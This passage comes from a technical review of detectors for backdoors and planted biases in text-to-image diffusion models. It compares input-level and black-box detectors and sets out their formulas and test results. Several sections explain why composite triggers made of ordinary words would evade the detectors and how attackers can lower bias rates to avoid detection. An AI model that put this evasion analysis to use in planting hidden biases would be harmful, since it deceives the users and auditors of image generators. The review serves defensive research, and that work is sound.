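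Such a search would still depend on leaks, because it can improve step by step only if one trigger word alone already changes the pictures. For "professor", the change is 45 percentage points, or almost 7 pictures in 15, which the search would probably detect. For the bald president in a red tie, one trigger word adds an average of about 5 percentage points, or less than one picture in 15. The search would usually discard that prompt and have to find the second word by chance.

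## What do detectors that look inside the model measure?

An auditor has to find the trigger before measuring the bias. Most backdoor detectors avoid that search by checking each prompt as people use the model. If a user types the trigger, the detector should flag that prompt.

These input-level detectors measure something in the computation that produces the picture, such as attention or neuron activity, rather than checking the picture itself for a red tie. They flag the prompt if the value is too far from what ordinary prompts produce. This requires access to the model's internals, which most defences for text-to-image models assume, as Li and colleagues note in their BlackMirror paper. The defender usually also has some clean prompts for comparison but knows nothing about the trigger or its effect.

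In most tests, half the prompts contain a trigger, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Researchers also report the AUROC, which is the chance that a random triggered prompt gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. The AUROC doesn't depend on the detector's threshold, and guessing also gives 50% on this measure.

### Attention maps that become alike

Each word in a prompt normally has its own attention map, which shows the parts of the picture it affects. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, noticed that a trigger can make the maps of all the other words resemble its own. Their explanation is that the trigger has to suppress the other words to produce the attacker's picture. They average each map over 50 denoising steps and calculate

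F = (1/L) Σ ‖M⁽ⁱ⁾ − M̄‖

Here L is the number of tokens, M⁽ⁱ⁾ is the map of token i, and M̄ is the average map. The bars stand for the square root of the summed squared differences. F is 0 if all the maps are identical, and T2IShield flags a prompt when F is below 2.5.

T2IShield was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4 against two attacks. The first replaces a letter with a lookalike from another alphabet, and the second uses trigger words such as "kitty" or the made-up "mignneko". T2IShield caught 97.8% of triggered prompts in the first test and 95.8% in the second, but only 92.5% and 66.1% of the prompts it flagged contained a trigger. If each test used equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, T2IShield flagged about 8% of clean prompts in the first and about half in the second. On the same assumption, a more complex version, which compares how the model's attention maps vary together and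 learns from examples of known backdoors, would have flagged about 23% of clean prompts in the second test.

The same group later reported that this signal misses newer attacks. In *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead measured how quickly attention changes from step to step. They found that the attention map for the marker that ends the prompt usually changes faster than the other maps on clean prompts and more slowly than them on triggered ones. Detection using this difference had an average AUROC of 87.7% across five attacks.

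### Neurons that react too strongly to one word

NaviT2I, which Zhai, Li and colleagues, in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, presented at a 2025 conference, removes one word at a time and measures how much the model's activity changes:

1. Replace each content word in turn with a blank, leaving words such as "a" and "by" alone.
2. Run only the first denoising step for the original prompt and for each altered version, always from the same noise.
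3. For each word k, divide the change in neuron activity by the change in the encoded prompt: V_k = δ(c, c_k) / ‖T(c) − T(c_k)‖.
4. Divide the largest V by the average of all the values below the 75th percentile.

In step 3, c is the original prompt, c_k is the prompt without word k, δ is the change in activity summed over the layers, and T is the text encoder. The division adjusts for important words, since removing one should change the model's activity.

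Take the prompt "kitty, a street sign by tall buildings", in which "kitty" is the trigger. The numbers are invented.

| Word removed | Change in activity | Change in encoded prompt | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| kitty | 4.8 | 8 | 0.60 |
| street | 1.0 | 5 | 0.20 |
| sign | 1.5 | 6 | 0.25 |
| tall | 0.6 | 4 | 0.15 |
| buildings | 1.5 | 5 | 0.30 |

The 75th percentile is 0.30, and the three values below it average 0.20, so the score is 0.60 / 0.20 = 3.0. Without "kitty", the score would be 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5.

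The threshold is the average score of clean prompts plus 1.2 standard deviations. If clean prompts average 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.4, the threshold is 2.08, and NaviT2I flags the prompt with "kitty" but not the one without it. If clean scores follow a bell curve, as the method assumes, this threshold would flag 11.5% of clean prompts.

Zhai and colleagues tested eight backdoors on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 1,000 COCO captions for each. NaviT2I averaged 89.3% accuracy and 96.3% AUROC. The better version of T2IShield averaged 67.6% accuracy and did little better than guessing on several backdoors that changed only a patch or an object. With those backdoors, the other words in the prompt still influence the picture, so their attention maps don't have to become alike.

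NaviT2I's accuracy was lowest on the phrase "beautiful cat", at 71.7%. If it flagged 11.5% of clean prompts there too, it caught only about 55% of the triggered ones, even though the researchers had kept only prompts on which the backdoor worked.

### Responses to scaled attention

T2IShield observes the model without disturbing it. SET, the detector that Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, describe, multiplies the attention scores by a factor λ before softmax turns them into weights:

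R^λ = softmax(λS)·V

S holds the scores and V holds the words' value vectors. If two words have scores of 1 and 0 at one point in the picture, their normal weights are 73% and 27%. Multiplying the scores by λ = 7 raises the first word's weight to 99.9%, while λ = 0.2 brings the split to 55% and 45%. SET uses five values of λ between 0.2 and 20 and records how far the attention output moves from its normal value during the first five denoising steps.

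Backdoors can make this movement larger or smaller, so SET flags unusual values in either direction. A small neural network learns from 1,000 clean prompts to map their measurements to points z near a fixed centre c. SET flags a prompt if ‖z − c‖² > R², where R is a radius the network also learns.

Across five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, SET had an average AUROC of 95.1% and an average accuracy of 84.8%. Accuracy was only 65.1% for the trigger "beautiful cat" and 64.9% for a trigger that is a sentence structure rather than particular words. The AUROC for the sentence structure was 92.9%, so the scores separated the two groups fairly well, but the learned boundary was in the wrong place. Attacks that target the signals detectors rely on have lowered detection rates.

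SET is also sensitive to its settings. With 1,000 clean prompts for training, the average AUROC was 95.1%, but it was 61.8% with 800 and 44.5% with 1,200. Reading seven denoising steps instead of five lowered the average to 68.3%. More clean data shouldn't make a sound detector worse than guessing, so the reported settings probably work better on these five attacks than they would on an unknown one.

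### Noise predictions that jump

*Backdoor Sentinel* presents a detector that needs no access to the model's weights. It uses a log of the noise the network predicts at each step, which a company could give to an auditor without handing over the model. For prompt c, the detector calculates the mean squared difference between neighbouring predictions:

TNC_t(c) = MSE(ε̂_t(c), ε̂_{t−1}(c))

On clean prompts, this value follows a fairly stable pattern. A trigger can make it jump when it pushes the process towards the attacker's picture. The detector estimates the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t at each step from 500 clean prompts, and flags a prompt if its value exceeds μ_t + k_t·σ_t at any step in roughly the first 30 of 50.

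The multiplier k_t ranges from 2.5, where clean prompts vary most, to 6, where they vary least. A constant 2.5 would give each step a 0.6% chance of a false alarm, or about a 17% chance of at least one over 30 independent steps. The real figure would probably be lower because neighbouring steps aren't independent, but checking many steps still calls for a stricter threshold. The auditor also needs a separate baseline for each strength of classifier-free guidance, because that setting changes the size of the predictions.

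In tests with five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, detection accuracy averaged 86.1%. It was above 90% for patches and for a trigger that replaced the whole picture, but about 75% for the two backdoors that swapped an object.

### Departures from normal dynamics

The newest of these detectors doesn't look for one particular symptom. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, train a network called NDDL on clean prompts to predict how the computation will develop. At each step, they summarise the attention, the unfinished image and the predicted noise in a list of numbers r_t. NDDL predicts the next list, and its error is

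E_t = (1/d)·‖r_{t+1} − r̂_{t+1}‖²

where r̂_{t+1} is the prediction and d is the length of the list. The detector averages the error over short windows of steps and uses the highest average as the prompt's score, so a brief disturbance doesn't disappear in an average over the whole process. As with NaviT2I, the threshold is the clean prompts' mean plus some number of standard deviations.

Against a patch backdoor, using attention, the image and the noise together gave an accuracy of 99%. Attention alone gave 63.5%, and the image or the noise alone gave less than 60%. The middle third of the denoising steps was the most informative.

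The researchers also retested older detectors, using 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts for each attack. The first two columns below are averages over five attacks, and each of the last two is from a single attack. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and PixArt-α use the newer transformer design. STEDF is another detector from 2026.

| Detector | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | PixArt-α |
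|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | 82.0% | 82.3% | not tested | not tested |
| NaviT2I | 90.0% | 87.0% | 83.8% | 85.5% |
| STEDF | 96.1% | 94.6% | not tested | not tested |
| NDDL | 98.1% | 98.0% | 91.2% | 92.3% |

The paper doesn't report false positive rates, but its accuracy figures put an upper limit on them. If all of NDDL's mistakes were false alarms, it would have flagged 3.8% of clean prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 17.6% on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

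### Why do the tests disagree?

NDDL's results suggest that white-box detection is nearly solved for the older models, but the other papers report less favourable results, especially for triggers made of ordinary words. The next table compares detection accuracy on one attack, which makes the model draw the wrong object when the prompt contains "beautiful cat" or, in *Backdoor Sentinel*, "beautiful dog". Where a paper tested both versions of T2IShield, the table shows the better one.

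| Test | T2IShield | NaviT2I | The paper's own new detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | 50.8% | 71.7% | NaviT2I |
| *Backdoor Sentinel* | 51.0% | 63.4% | 74.4% |
| Li and colleagues (SET) | 49.7% | 61.2% | 65.1% |
| Li and colleagues (NDDL) | 85.3% | 94.8% | 98.5% |

NaviT2I scores 23 percentage points higher in the NDDL paper than in its creators' own tests. The version of Stable Diffusion can't explain the gap. The first three papers used version 1.4 and the NDDL paper used 1.5, but *Backdoor Sentinel* also tested NaviT2I on 1.5 and got 66.1%. The prompts may explain part of the gap, because the NDDL tests used prompts from real users of image generators, while the others used captions of photographs.

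Another possible reason is how often the backdoor worked. In *Backdoor Sentinel*, the trigger phrase produced the attacker's object in only 46.8% of pictures. A prompt still counts as triggered when the backdoor fails, so a detector can be marked wrong for not flagging a prompt on which the backdoor didn't work. The NDDL paper doesn't give a success rate for its version of the attack.

Test results also conflict for newer models. *Backdoor Sentinel* found NaviT2I no better than guessing on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (51.2%), while its own detector reached 81.1%. Those tests used patch backdoors, whereas the NDDL paper used a lookalike letter on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Each group's detector had the best average in that group's comparison, and the NDDL paper didn't include SET or the noise detector. NDDL is the strongest candidate, but its margin over the other 2026 detectors is unknown.

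### Would a planted bias leave the same trace?

None of these papers tests the biased models of Naseh and colleagues, although *Backdoor Sentinel* cites their work. The papers usually test backdoors triggered by lookalike letters, an invisible character, made-up words, the sentence "I like this photo." or short phrases such as "cool car". Most of these backdoors add a patch, swap an object or replace the whole picture.

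A made-up word has almost no ordinary meaning, so most of its effect on the model's computation comes from the backdoor. Ordinary words like "president" and "writing" affect the computation in any model, and the backdoor only adds to that effect. Without a test, the detectors' definitions are the best guide to whether they would detect this difference, so the conclusions below are inferences.

T2IShield would probably miss the backdoor that makes the president bald. The picture still contains a president who is writing a letter, so each word should keep its own attention map. The method struggled with patches for the same reason.

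The case for NaviT2I is better. Zhai and colleagues argue that a trigger of several words should still be detectable, because an attacker who wants to stay hidden makes the backdoor depend on all of them. Removing any one word would then switch off the backdoor and cause a large change inside the model. In the tests by Naseh and colleagues, one trigger word alone rarely produced a bald president in a red tie, so removing either word should remove most of the bias. The argument is weaker for the female professor, because "professor" alone produced a woman almost as often as both trigger words together, so removing "cinematic" would change little.

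NaviT2I's formula can also miss short prompts with two trigger words. Suppose the trigger words "president" and "writing" have V values of 0.45 and 0.40, and the ordinary word "letter" has a value of 0.20. Only the highest value is above the 75th percentile, so "writing" stays in the average and the score is 0.45 / 0.30 = 1.5, well below the threshold of 2.08 in the earlier example. If "writing" had a value of 0.20 instead, the score would be 2.25 and NaviT2I would flag the prompt. Prompts with five or more content words don't have this problem, because the formula then leaves both high values out of the average.

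Dividing by the change in the encoded prompt can also lower V when the trigger is an ordinary word. If the backdoor is in the denoising network, removing an invisible character may barely change the encoded prompt, so even a moderate change in activity gives a high V. Removing the word "writing" changes the prompt's meaning, and therefore its encoding, so the same backdoor effect would give a lower V.

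NaviT2I may also miss backdoors that carry a bias because it reads only the first denoising step, while the findings of Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that hair and clothing take shape later. *Backdoor Sentinel* offers a similar explanation for NaviT2I's 52.7% accuracy on one object-swapping backdoor, whose disturbance appeared mainly in the middle and later steps.

The noise detector covers more steps, but a planted bias may not cause a jump. The clean model already drew some bald presidents in red ties, so the backdoor only has to make that picture more common, and every step toward it could look normal. A patch or a zebra is different because the clean model would almost never draw it from the same prompt.

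NDDL could miss the bias for the same reason. Its mathematical argument assumes that the prediction error on normal behaviour is at most η. If a backdoor disturbs a step by δ, the error on a triggered prompt is at least δ − η. That error is certain to exceed the normal error only when δ is more than twice η, and changing a tie might disturb the step by less than that. SET's proof has a similar gap. It shows that clean and triggered prompts separate if they differ in their average sensitivity to scaling, but it doesn't show that they do differ.

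A planted bias may still leave a trace. Tampering could change the model's computation in ways that have little to do with the visible attribute, and NDDL combines enough measurements that it might detect those changes.

The closest experimental evidence comes from NaviT2I's results on two other backdoors. The detector was 91.8% accurate on a backdoor triggered by a lookalike letter, even though it changed only the picture's style. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the trigger was "beautiful cat", which swapped a whole object. An odd trigger therefore seems to help the detector more than a large change in the picture does, although the two attacks tamper with different parts of the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trigger. If this pattern holds, a composite trigger of common words would be hard to detect both because the words are ordinary and because the change to the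 picture is small.

A proper test would need clean prompts that share content with the triggered ones. In the "beautiful dog" test in *Backdoor Sentinel*, all 500 triggered prompts mentioned a dog and none of the 500 clean ones did, so a detector that responded only to dogs would have scored 100%. Zhai and colleagues avoided this problem by including cats in their clean prompts. For the bald president, the clean set should include prompts about presidents who aren't writing and prompts about other people who are, because neither kind is meant to activate a backdoor with a composite trigger.

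### When almost every alarm is false

When half the prompts in a test contain a trigger, the results are a poor guide to how often an alarm would be right in ordinary use. In the Midjourney collection, "president" and "writing" appear together in one prompt in 3.7 million. At that rate, a detector that flagged 11.5% of clean prompts would raise about 425,000 false alarms for each prompt with that trigger, and one that flagged only 1% would still raise 37,000.

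The operator would therefore need a second check, such as the one in T2IShield, which also tries to identify the trigger. It splits a flagged prompt in half, generates a picture from each half and continues with a half whose picture closely resembles the one from the full prompt. If neither does, it dismisses the prompt as a false alarm. This assumes that the whole trigger is in one half. "A president writing a letter" splits into "a president" and "writing a letter", so neither half activates the backdoor, and T2IShield could dismiss a correct alarm. If the picture of a president were similar enough anyway, the search would continue and could wrongly identify "president" alone as the trigger.

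NDDL's method of finding the trigger suits composite triggers better. It replaces each word in turn with words such as "the" or "of" and checks how far the prompt's score falls. Replacing either "president" or "writing" should lower the score, so the method could identify both. With "cool car" as the trigger, it found every trigger token in 98.5% of prompts. But it can work on the bald-president backdoor only if the bias raises the score.

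## Can a detector that sees only prompts and images recognise a triggered bias?

Customers of a commercial image generator can't see its attention maps or noise predictions, so they need a black-box detector, which works from prompts and images alone. Two such detectors, UFID and BlackMirror, rely on a backdoor's effect persisting when the rest of the prompt changes. UFID checks for this persistence in the whole image, while BlackMirror checks individual objects. Neither has a published test on a bias like the bald president in a red tie, so the conclusions below about planted bias are inferences from how the methods work.

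### UFID: pictures that are too alike

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *UFID*, argue that a trigger gives the model a shortcut to the attacker's picture, so other changes to the prompt should make little difference. UFID checks each prompt in four steps:

1. Make four variants of the prompt by adding a random phrase to each, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer".
2. Generate one picture from the original prompt and one from each variant.
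3. Convert the five pictures into vectors with an image encoder such as CLIP, and average the cosine similarity over all ten pairs.
4. Flag the prompt if the average is above a threshold.

In its developers' own tests on text-to-image models, the detector's AUROC ranged from 81% to 96%. It was highest for a backdoor that always produces the same picture.

In the BlackMirror paper, Li and colleagues measured the similarity that UFID relies on for several kinds of backdoor.

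| What the backdoor does | Similarity, clean prompts | Similarity, triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Produces one fixed picture | 0.817 | 0.945 |
| Replaces the whole request with "cat" | 0.799 | 0.931 |
| Swaps a dog for a cat | 0.748 | 0.757 |
| Adds a patch | 0.748 | 0.767 |
| Makes the picture black and white | 0.748 | 0.764 |

The gap is large only when the backdoor overrides the whole prompt. If it changes one part of the picture, the rest still varies with the prompt, and the five pictures differ from one another about as much as clean ones do. A backdoor that adds a red tie changes less of the picture than one that turns it black and white, so UFID would almost certainly miss it.

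Guan and colleagues acknowledge that UFID works poorly when backdoored pictures are as varied as clean ones. In a longer version of the paper, *UFID* (2024), they add a second score that rises when the CLIP similarity between picture and prompt is low. With this addition, the AUROC was 94% for a swapped object, 90% for a patch and 86% for a style. The result for patches is surprising, since CLIP similarity did worse than guessing on a patch backdoor in the BlackMirror tests. The second score can't help when the biased detail, such as a president's tie, doesn't contradict the prompt.

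UFID also did poorly when other researchers tested it. In the NDDL paper, Li and colleagues measured its accuracy at 52.7% to 71.5% for five backdoors on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, its accuracy was 42.2% and its AUROC was 40.1%, both worse than guessing.

One possible reason is that UFID's threshold is too low for ordinary use. UFID sets the threshold by generating pictures from 20 different clean prompts, calculating each picture's average similarity to the others, and taking the highest average. Because the prompts are unrelated, these pictures should be less alike than five pictures from variants of one prompt. The original tests would have hidden this problem because they used collections of Pokémon and celebrity faces, in which all the pictures have similar subjects.

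Newer models may also produce clean pictures that are similar enough to cause a false alarm. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) reports that long, detailed prompts produce very similar pictures across different seeds, including on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Adding a random phrase to the end of such a prompt might not vary the pictures enough to prevent the false alarm.

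### BlackMirror: differences that persist

BlackMirror compares the objects in the picture with those in the prompt, then checks whether any differences survive when the prompt changes:

1. A language model lists the objects in the prompt.
2. A vision-language model lists the objects in the picture several times. BlackMirror keeps those that appear in at least half of the lists.
3. The language model compares the two sets and sorts the objects into matched, added and missing.
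4. BlackMirror randomly removes matched objects from the prompt and generates five new pictures.
5. For each added or missing object, the vision-language model answers whether each new picture contains it.
6. BlackMirror flags the prompt if at least one difference is stable enough across the five pictures.

The stability of an object o is

s(o) = (1/5) Σ pᵢ(o) if the object was added

s(o) = (1/5) Σ (1 − pᵢ(o)) if the object was missing

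Here pᵢ(o) is the probability that the vision-language model gives to "yes" rather than "no" for picture i. The highest s(o) is the prompt's stability score, and BlackMirror flags the prompt if this score exceeds 0.999.

Suppose a backdoor turns a "beautiful cat" into a zebra, and the prompt is "a beautiful cat beside a fence". The picture shows a zebra, a fence and a tree. The fence matches the prompt, but the cat is missing, and the prompt didn't mention a zebra or a tree. BlackMirror removes the fence from the prompt and generates five pictures of "a beautiful cat". If all five show a zebra, the zebra's score will be close to 1. If only two show a tree, the tree's score will be about 0.4, and BlackMirror will treat it as an ordinary detail the model filled in.

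The threshold of 0.999 is very strict. The five probabilities can fall short of 1 by a total of only 0.005, so one picture with a probability of 0.99 prevents a flag. Li and colleagues chose 0.999 by comparing several thresholds. For a backdoor that swaps a dog for a cat, BlackMirror caught every triggered prompt at a threshold of 0.5 but also flagged 50% of clean ones. At 0.999, it caught about 90% of triggered prompts and flagged 14% of clean ones. At 0.9999, it caught only 50% and still flagged 14%.

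BlackMirror has one yes-or-no check for patches, meaning parts of the picture that look pasted in, and another for six styles, including watercolour and pixel art.

### How the two compare

Li and colleagues compared the two detectors on the eight backdoored versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that they also used to test CLIP similarity. The F1 score combines precision (P), the share of alarms that are correct, with recall (R), the share of triggered prompts that the detector detects: F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

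| What the backdoor changes | F1, UFID | F1, BlackMirror | False positive rate, UFID | False positive rate, BlackMirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object (invisible character) | 66.7 | 87.0 | 52.0% | 14.3% |
| Object ("beautiful cat") | 60.9 | 85.7 | 37.9% | 10.3% |
| Object (placeholder token) | 63.0 | 97.8 | 51.9% | 0% |
| Whole request (lookalike letter) | 94.6 | 98.0 | 60.0% | 4.0% |
| Whole image | 90.9 | 80.0 | 0% | 28.1% |
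| Patch | 68.9 | 90.6 | 60.0% | 16.0% |
| Style (lookalike letter) | 62.5 | 90.9 | 68.4% | 20.0% |
| Style (invisible character) | 71.0 | 85.7 | 60.0% | 28.0% |
| **Average** | **72.3** | **89.5** | **48.8%** | **15.1%** |

BlackMirror did better on every backdoor except the one that produces a fixed picture. Its average F1 was slightly higher than that of NaviT2I (87.1), which needs access to the model's internals. However, NaviT2I had fewer false positives (9.3%).

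Most of BlackMirror's advantage depends on checking whether differences between the image and the prompt persist. Without that step, it flagged 93.1% of clean prompts, because nearly every image contains something the prompt doesn't mention.

The false positive rates are less precise than they look. Li and colleagues describe 200 prompts per test, but the percentages fit only about 50 prompts. For example, 14.29% is 4 out of 28 clean prompts, and 10.34% is 3 out of 29. If that reading is right, the average of 15.1% comes from 33 false alarms on 216 clean prompts, and the true rate could plausibly be between 11% and 21%.

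Some of these false alarms may also have been correct, because Li and colleagues counted a prompt as clean if it contained the trigger but the picture didn't show the backdoor's effect. BlackMirror could still have flagged such a prompt if the effect appeared in the five new pictures.

In a second test with different targets, BlackMirror's averages were similar, with an F1 of 88.5 and a false positive rate of 11.0%. But it caught only 52% of triggered prompts when the backdoor replaced motorbikes with bikes, probably because its instructions treat two names as a match if one is a type of the other, and "bike" can include motorbikes. Under the same rule, a golden doodle would match "dog", so BlackMirror would miss a backdoor that makes most dogs golden doodles.

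### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger. With a false positive rate of 15.1%, BlackMirror would raise

0.151 × 99,999 ≈ 15,100

false alarms for at most one true alarm. About 85% of its alarms were correct in the test, where half the prompts contained a trigger, but fewer than one in 15,000 would be correct here.

Running the check again on flagged prompts would help if the false alarms were independent. A second round would reduce the rate from 15.1% to 2.3%, and seven rounds would reduce it to less than one per 100,000 clean prompts. But many false alarms would recur. For example, Cohen and colleagues found that FLUX.1 Schnell always drew a playing dog on grass, so BlackMirror could flag a prompt for a playing dog in every round if the prompt doesn't mention grass.

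Some prompts could cause a similar problem because the model doesn't understand them. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2025) found that Midjourney often responds to unfamiliar words with one of a few stock images. For example, "pagpag", a Filipino dish made from leftovers, can produce a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face. BlackMirror would record the woman and the cloud as additions, find no matched object to remove, and probably get much the same picture again. UFID might avoid this mistake because a familiar phrase such as "Iron Man" tends to override the unfamiliar word.

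### Would BlackMirror catch a planted bias?

#### It may not check the attribute

BlackMirror looks for objects, patches and six styles, which don't include baldness, age, skin tone or a yellow wall. A tie is an object, but BlackMirror would check for a tie of any colour, and many presidents in the clean model's pictures probably wear one. A Nike T-shirt has the same problem if the vision-language model lists it only as a shirt.

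A developer could add questions about colours, brands and people's appearance. But every picture of a person shows an age, a skin tone and a hairstyle, so BlackMirror would have many more differences to check and more chances to raise a false alarm.

#### The bias may not appear every time

Suppose BlackMirror did check for a bald president in a red tie. Naseh and colleagues measured a bias rate of 64.6% across varied prompts. If the five pictures are independent, the chance that all of them show the attribute is 0.646⁵, or about 11%. BlackMirror checks for the attribute only if a separate first picture also shows it, which lowers the overall chance to about 7%.

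The result is very different for some individual prompts. The next table shows the same calculation for the rates Naseh and colleagues measured, both across varied prompts and with one short, fixed prompt per backdoor.

| Planted attribute | Bias rate, varied prompts | Chance of five in five | Bias rate, one fixed prompt | Chance of five in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald president, red tie | 64.6% | 11% | 88.6% | 55% |
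| Old Chinese person | 68.8% | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Female professor | 68.5% | 15% | 99.4% | 97% |
| Dark-skinned doctor | 80.8% | 34% | 100% | 100% |
| Einstein in a top hat | 47.4% | 2% | 74.3% | 23% |

The 11% figure is correct only if every prompt has the same bias rate. If the rate varies between prompts, the figure is higher, up to 64.6% when the backdoor always works on some prompts and never on the rest.

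A rule that required only three pictures out of five would catch more. A bias rate of 64.6% would meet it about 76% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the clean model's rate of 12.0%. But BlackMirror would have to apply the same rule to every other detail in the picture, and false alarms increased quickly in the tests with lower thresholds.

An attacker can also lower the bias rate deliberately. Guan and colleagues simulated this against UFID by mixing clean pictures into the backdoor's target. Detection became harder, but the attack soon failed because it was meant to produce one particular picture. An attacker who plants a bias loses much less, because a bald president in two-thirds of pictures still achieves the aim.

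#### BlackMirror may remove the trigger

BlackMirror removes matched objects from the prompt on the assumption that they are unrelated to the trigger. This works for "beautiful cat" because the backdoor makes the model draw a zebra instead of a cat, so "cat" has no match in the image and stays in the prompt.

In "a president writing a letter", the president and the letter both appear in the picture, so BlackMirror may remove either from the prompt. Without "president", the trigger is incomplete and the bias mostly disappears. BlackMirror would then classify the red tie as an ordinary detail. If each of the five prompts had a 50% chance of losing "president", all five would keep it only about 3% of the time.

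This problem affects any backdoor whose trigger includes an object that the model still draws correctly. UFID avoids it by adding phrases to the prompt while keeping all the original words. BlackMirror could do the same, but the new pictures might then vary less, and ordinary details would persist more often.

### Does stability show that a bias was planted?

Some natural biases are extremely stable, although Li and colleagues argue that they often disappear when the prompt changes slightly, while a backdoor's effect is stable. Their argument may hold for a tree in the background. But *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Cascade each produced 50 pictures of doctors, all of them men. A check for gender would almost certainly find a man in all five pictures, even though neither model had been tampered with.

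Changing the wording doesn't reliably remove such a bias. In *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), four generations of Stable Diffusion generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations, using five phrasings, and 76.4% of the pictures showed men. At that rate, five pictures would all show men about 26% of the time. That is more than twice as often as five pictures from the backdoored model would all show a bald president in a red tie.

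Natural biases may also become more stable as models change. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) tested whether current models vary details the prompt leaves open, such as the colour of an apple, and found that they often lack diversity. *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026) reports that, in a newer type of model, pictures from different seeds tend to settle on similar layouts in the first denoising steps. If clean models vary their pictures less, more of their natural biases will pass a stability test.

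Stability is much more informative if the auditor can run the same test on a clean copy. At the bias rates for varied prompts, the tampered model is about 4,500 times as likely as the clean one to draw five bald presidents in red ties in a row, because (0.646 / 0.120)⁵ ≈ 4,500. For the old Chinese person, the ratio is only about 9, because the clean model already draws one 43.9% of the time. If an attacker planted a bias toward male doctors in a model that already drew every doctor as a man, the ratio would be 1, and no number of pictures could reveal the tampering.

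## How well do tools made for planted bias work?

AutoDebias (Cai et al., CVPR 2026) seems to be the only detector tested on a wide range of planted biases. It is good at naming an unusual attribute once it has a prompt containing the trigger. The published tests don't show how often it would raise a false alarm on an untampered model. Whether it catches a moderate bias depends heavily on one threshold.

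### How AutoDebias names a bias

Unlike OpenBias, which gets its questions from captions, AutoDebias starts from the pictures:

1. Generate a few pictures from one prompt.
2. Give the prompt and the pictures to a vision-language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash), which lists details that keep appearing although the prompt didn't request them. For each detail it also suggests up to two alternatives, such as "full hair" for a bald head.
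3. Count the pictures that show each detail.
4. Keep a detail only if at least three pictures show it and

count / number of pictures − expected share > τ

In the preprint by Cai and colleagues, the threshold τ is 0.6. Suppose nine of ten presidents are bald and the expected share is 10%. The difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is above the threshold, so AutoDebias keeps baldness. If four of the ten wear a blue tie and the expected share is 20%, the difference is 0.2, which is below the threshold, so AutoDebias discards the tie.

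This design detects attributes nobody asks about, because the vision-language model can name what appears in the pictures, such as a sleeve tattoo. The auditor needs ten pictures instead of the thousand that OpenBias uses for each attribute. Detection also needs no access to the image model's internals.

Cai and colleagues planted 17 biases in Stable Diffusion 2. The table shows AutoDebias's detection accuracy when it was given three, five or ten pictures at a time, averaged over three rounds of testing.

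| Category | 3 pictures | 5 pictures | 10 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| General biases (gender, race, age) | 82.4% | 91.2% | 98.7% |
| Hairstyles | 58.8% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Headwear | 80.0% | 83.3% | 96.2% |
| Facial features | 58.9% | 53.3% | 73.0% |
| Accessories | 60.4% | 85.2% | 97.1% |
| **Average** | **68.1%** | **78.6%** | **91.6%** |

The average with ten pictures is far above OpenBias's 31.1%. The 97.1% on accessories is a strong result, given that nobody specified tattoos in advance as something to look for.

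### What does 91.6% measure?

As in the OpenBias test, people had already done the hardest part of the search by selecting pictures that clearly showed the planted attribute. The score therefore measures how often AutoDebias names a bias that is plainly visible in the pictures it receives.

The detection test also covered fewer than 17 biases. According to the supplement by Cai and colleagues, it used one backdoor from each category: the dark-skinned doctor, the bald president, a female surgeon in a cowboy hat, a dentist with a moustache and a barista with a sleeve tattoo. The 98.7% for "general biases" therefore comes from a skin-tone backdoor and is little evidence of how well gender or age biases can be detected.

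Using hand-picked pictures hides a weakness of small samples. With three pictures, the rule requires all three to show the attribute. Hand-picked pictures meet this requirement easily, so the errors in the first column probably come mostly from the vision-language model failing to name what the pictures show. In ordinary use, a bias with a rate of 64.6% would appear in all three pictures only 27% of the time, even if the vision-language model made no mistakes.

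#### False alarms

The most serious gap is that Cai and colleagues report no test on an untampered model. They tell the vision-language model that the pictures "must contain biases", so it will probably report a bias in any pictures it receives. Only the count and the threshold then prevent a harmless pattern in an untampered model's pictures from raising a false alarm.

AutoDebias's F1 score averaged 88.7% with ten pictures, which means that at most about one in five of its alarms in the test was false, assuming the usual definition of F1. If it had found every planted bias, about 80% of its alarms would have been correct (0.887 / (2 − 0.887) ≈ 0.80). If it missed some, a larger share must have been correct. But the test used pictures chosen because they showed a planted bias, and the result could be very different for a model without one.

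Natural biases would be a likely source of false alarms. Two untampered models mentioned earlier drew only men in 50 pictures of doctors. With an expected share of 50%, the difference is 0.5, which is below a threshold of 0.6 but well above one of 0.3. An alarm from AutoDebias would correctly flag the pictures as biased, but it would not be evidence of tampering. The preprint reports 91.6% accuracy on "harmful patterns", and the conference abstract by Cai and colleagues gives the same figure for "malicious patterns", although the method has no way to distinguish the two.

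The benchmark makes this harder to judge because several of its planted biases resemble what a clean model might draw anyway. Cai and colleagues list a walking detective in a fedora, a performing magician in a top hat and a waiter in a bow tie. They report how often the tampered models showed the planted biases, mostly between 80% and 100% of the time, but not how often the clean model did. If the clean model already drew most magicians in top hats, the backdoor added little and AutoDebias found a natural bias.

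### How much depends on the threshold?

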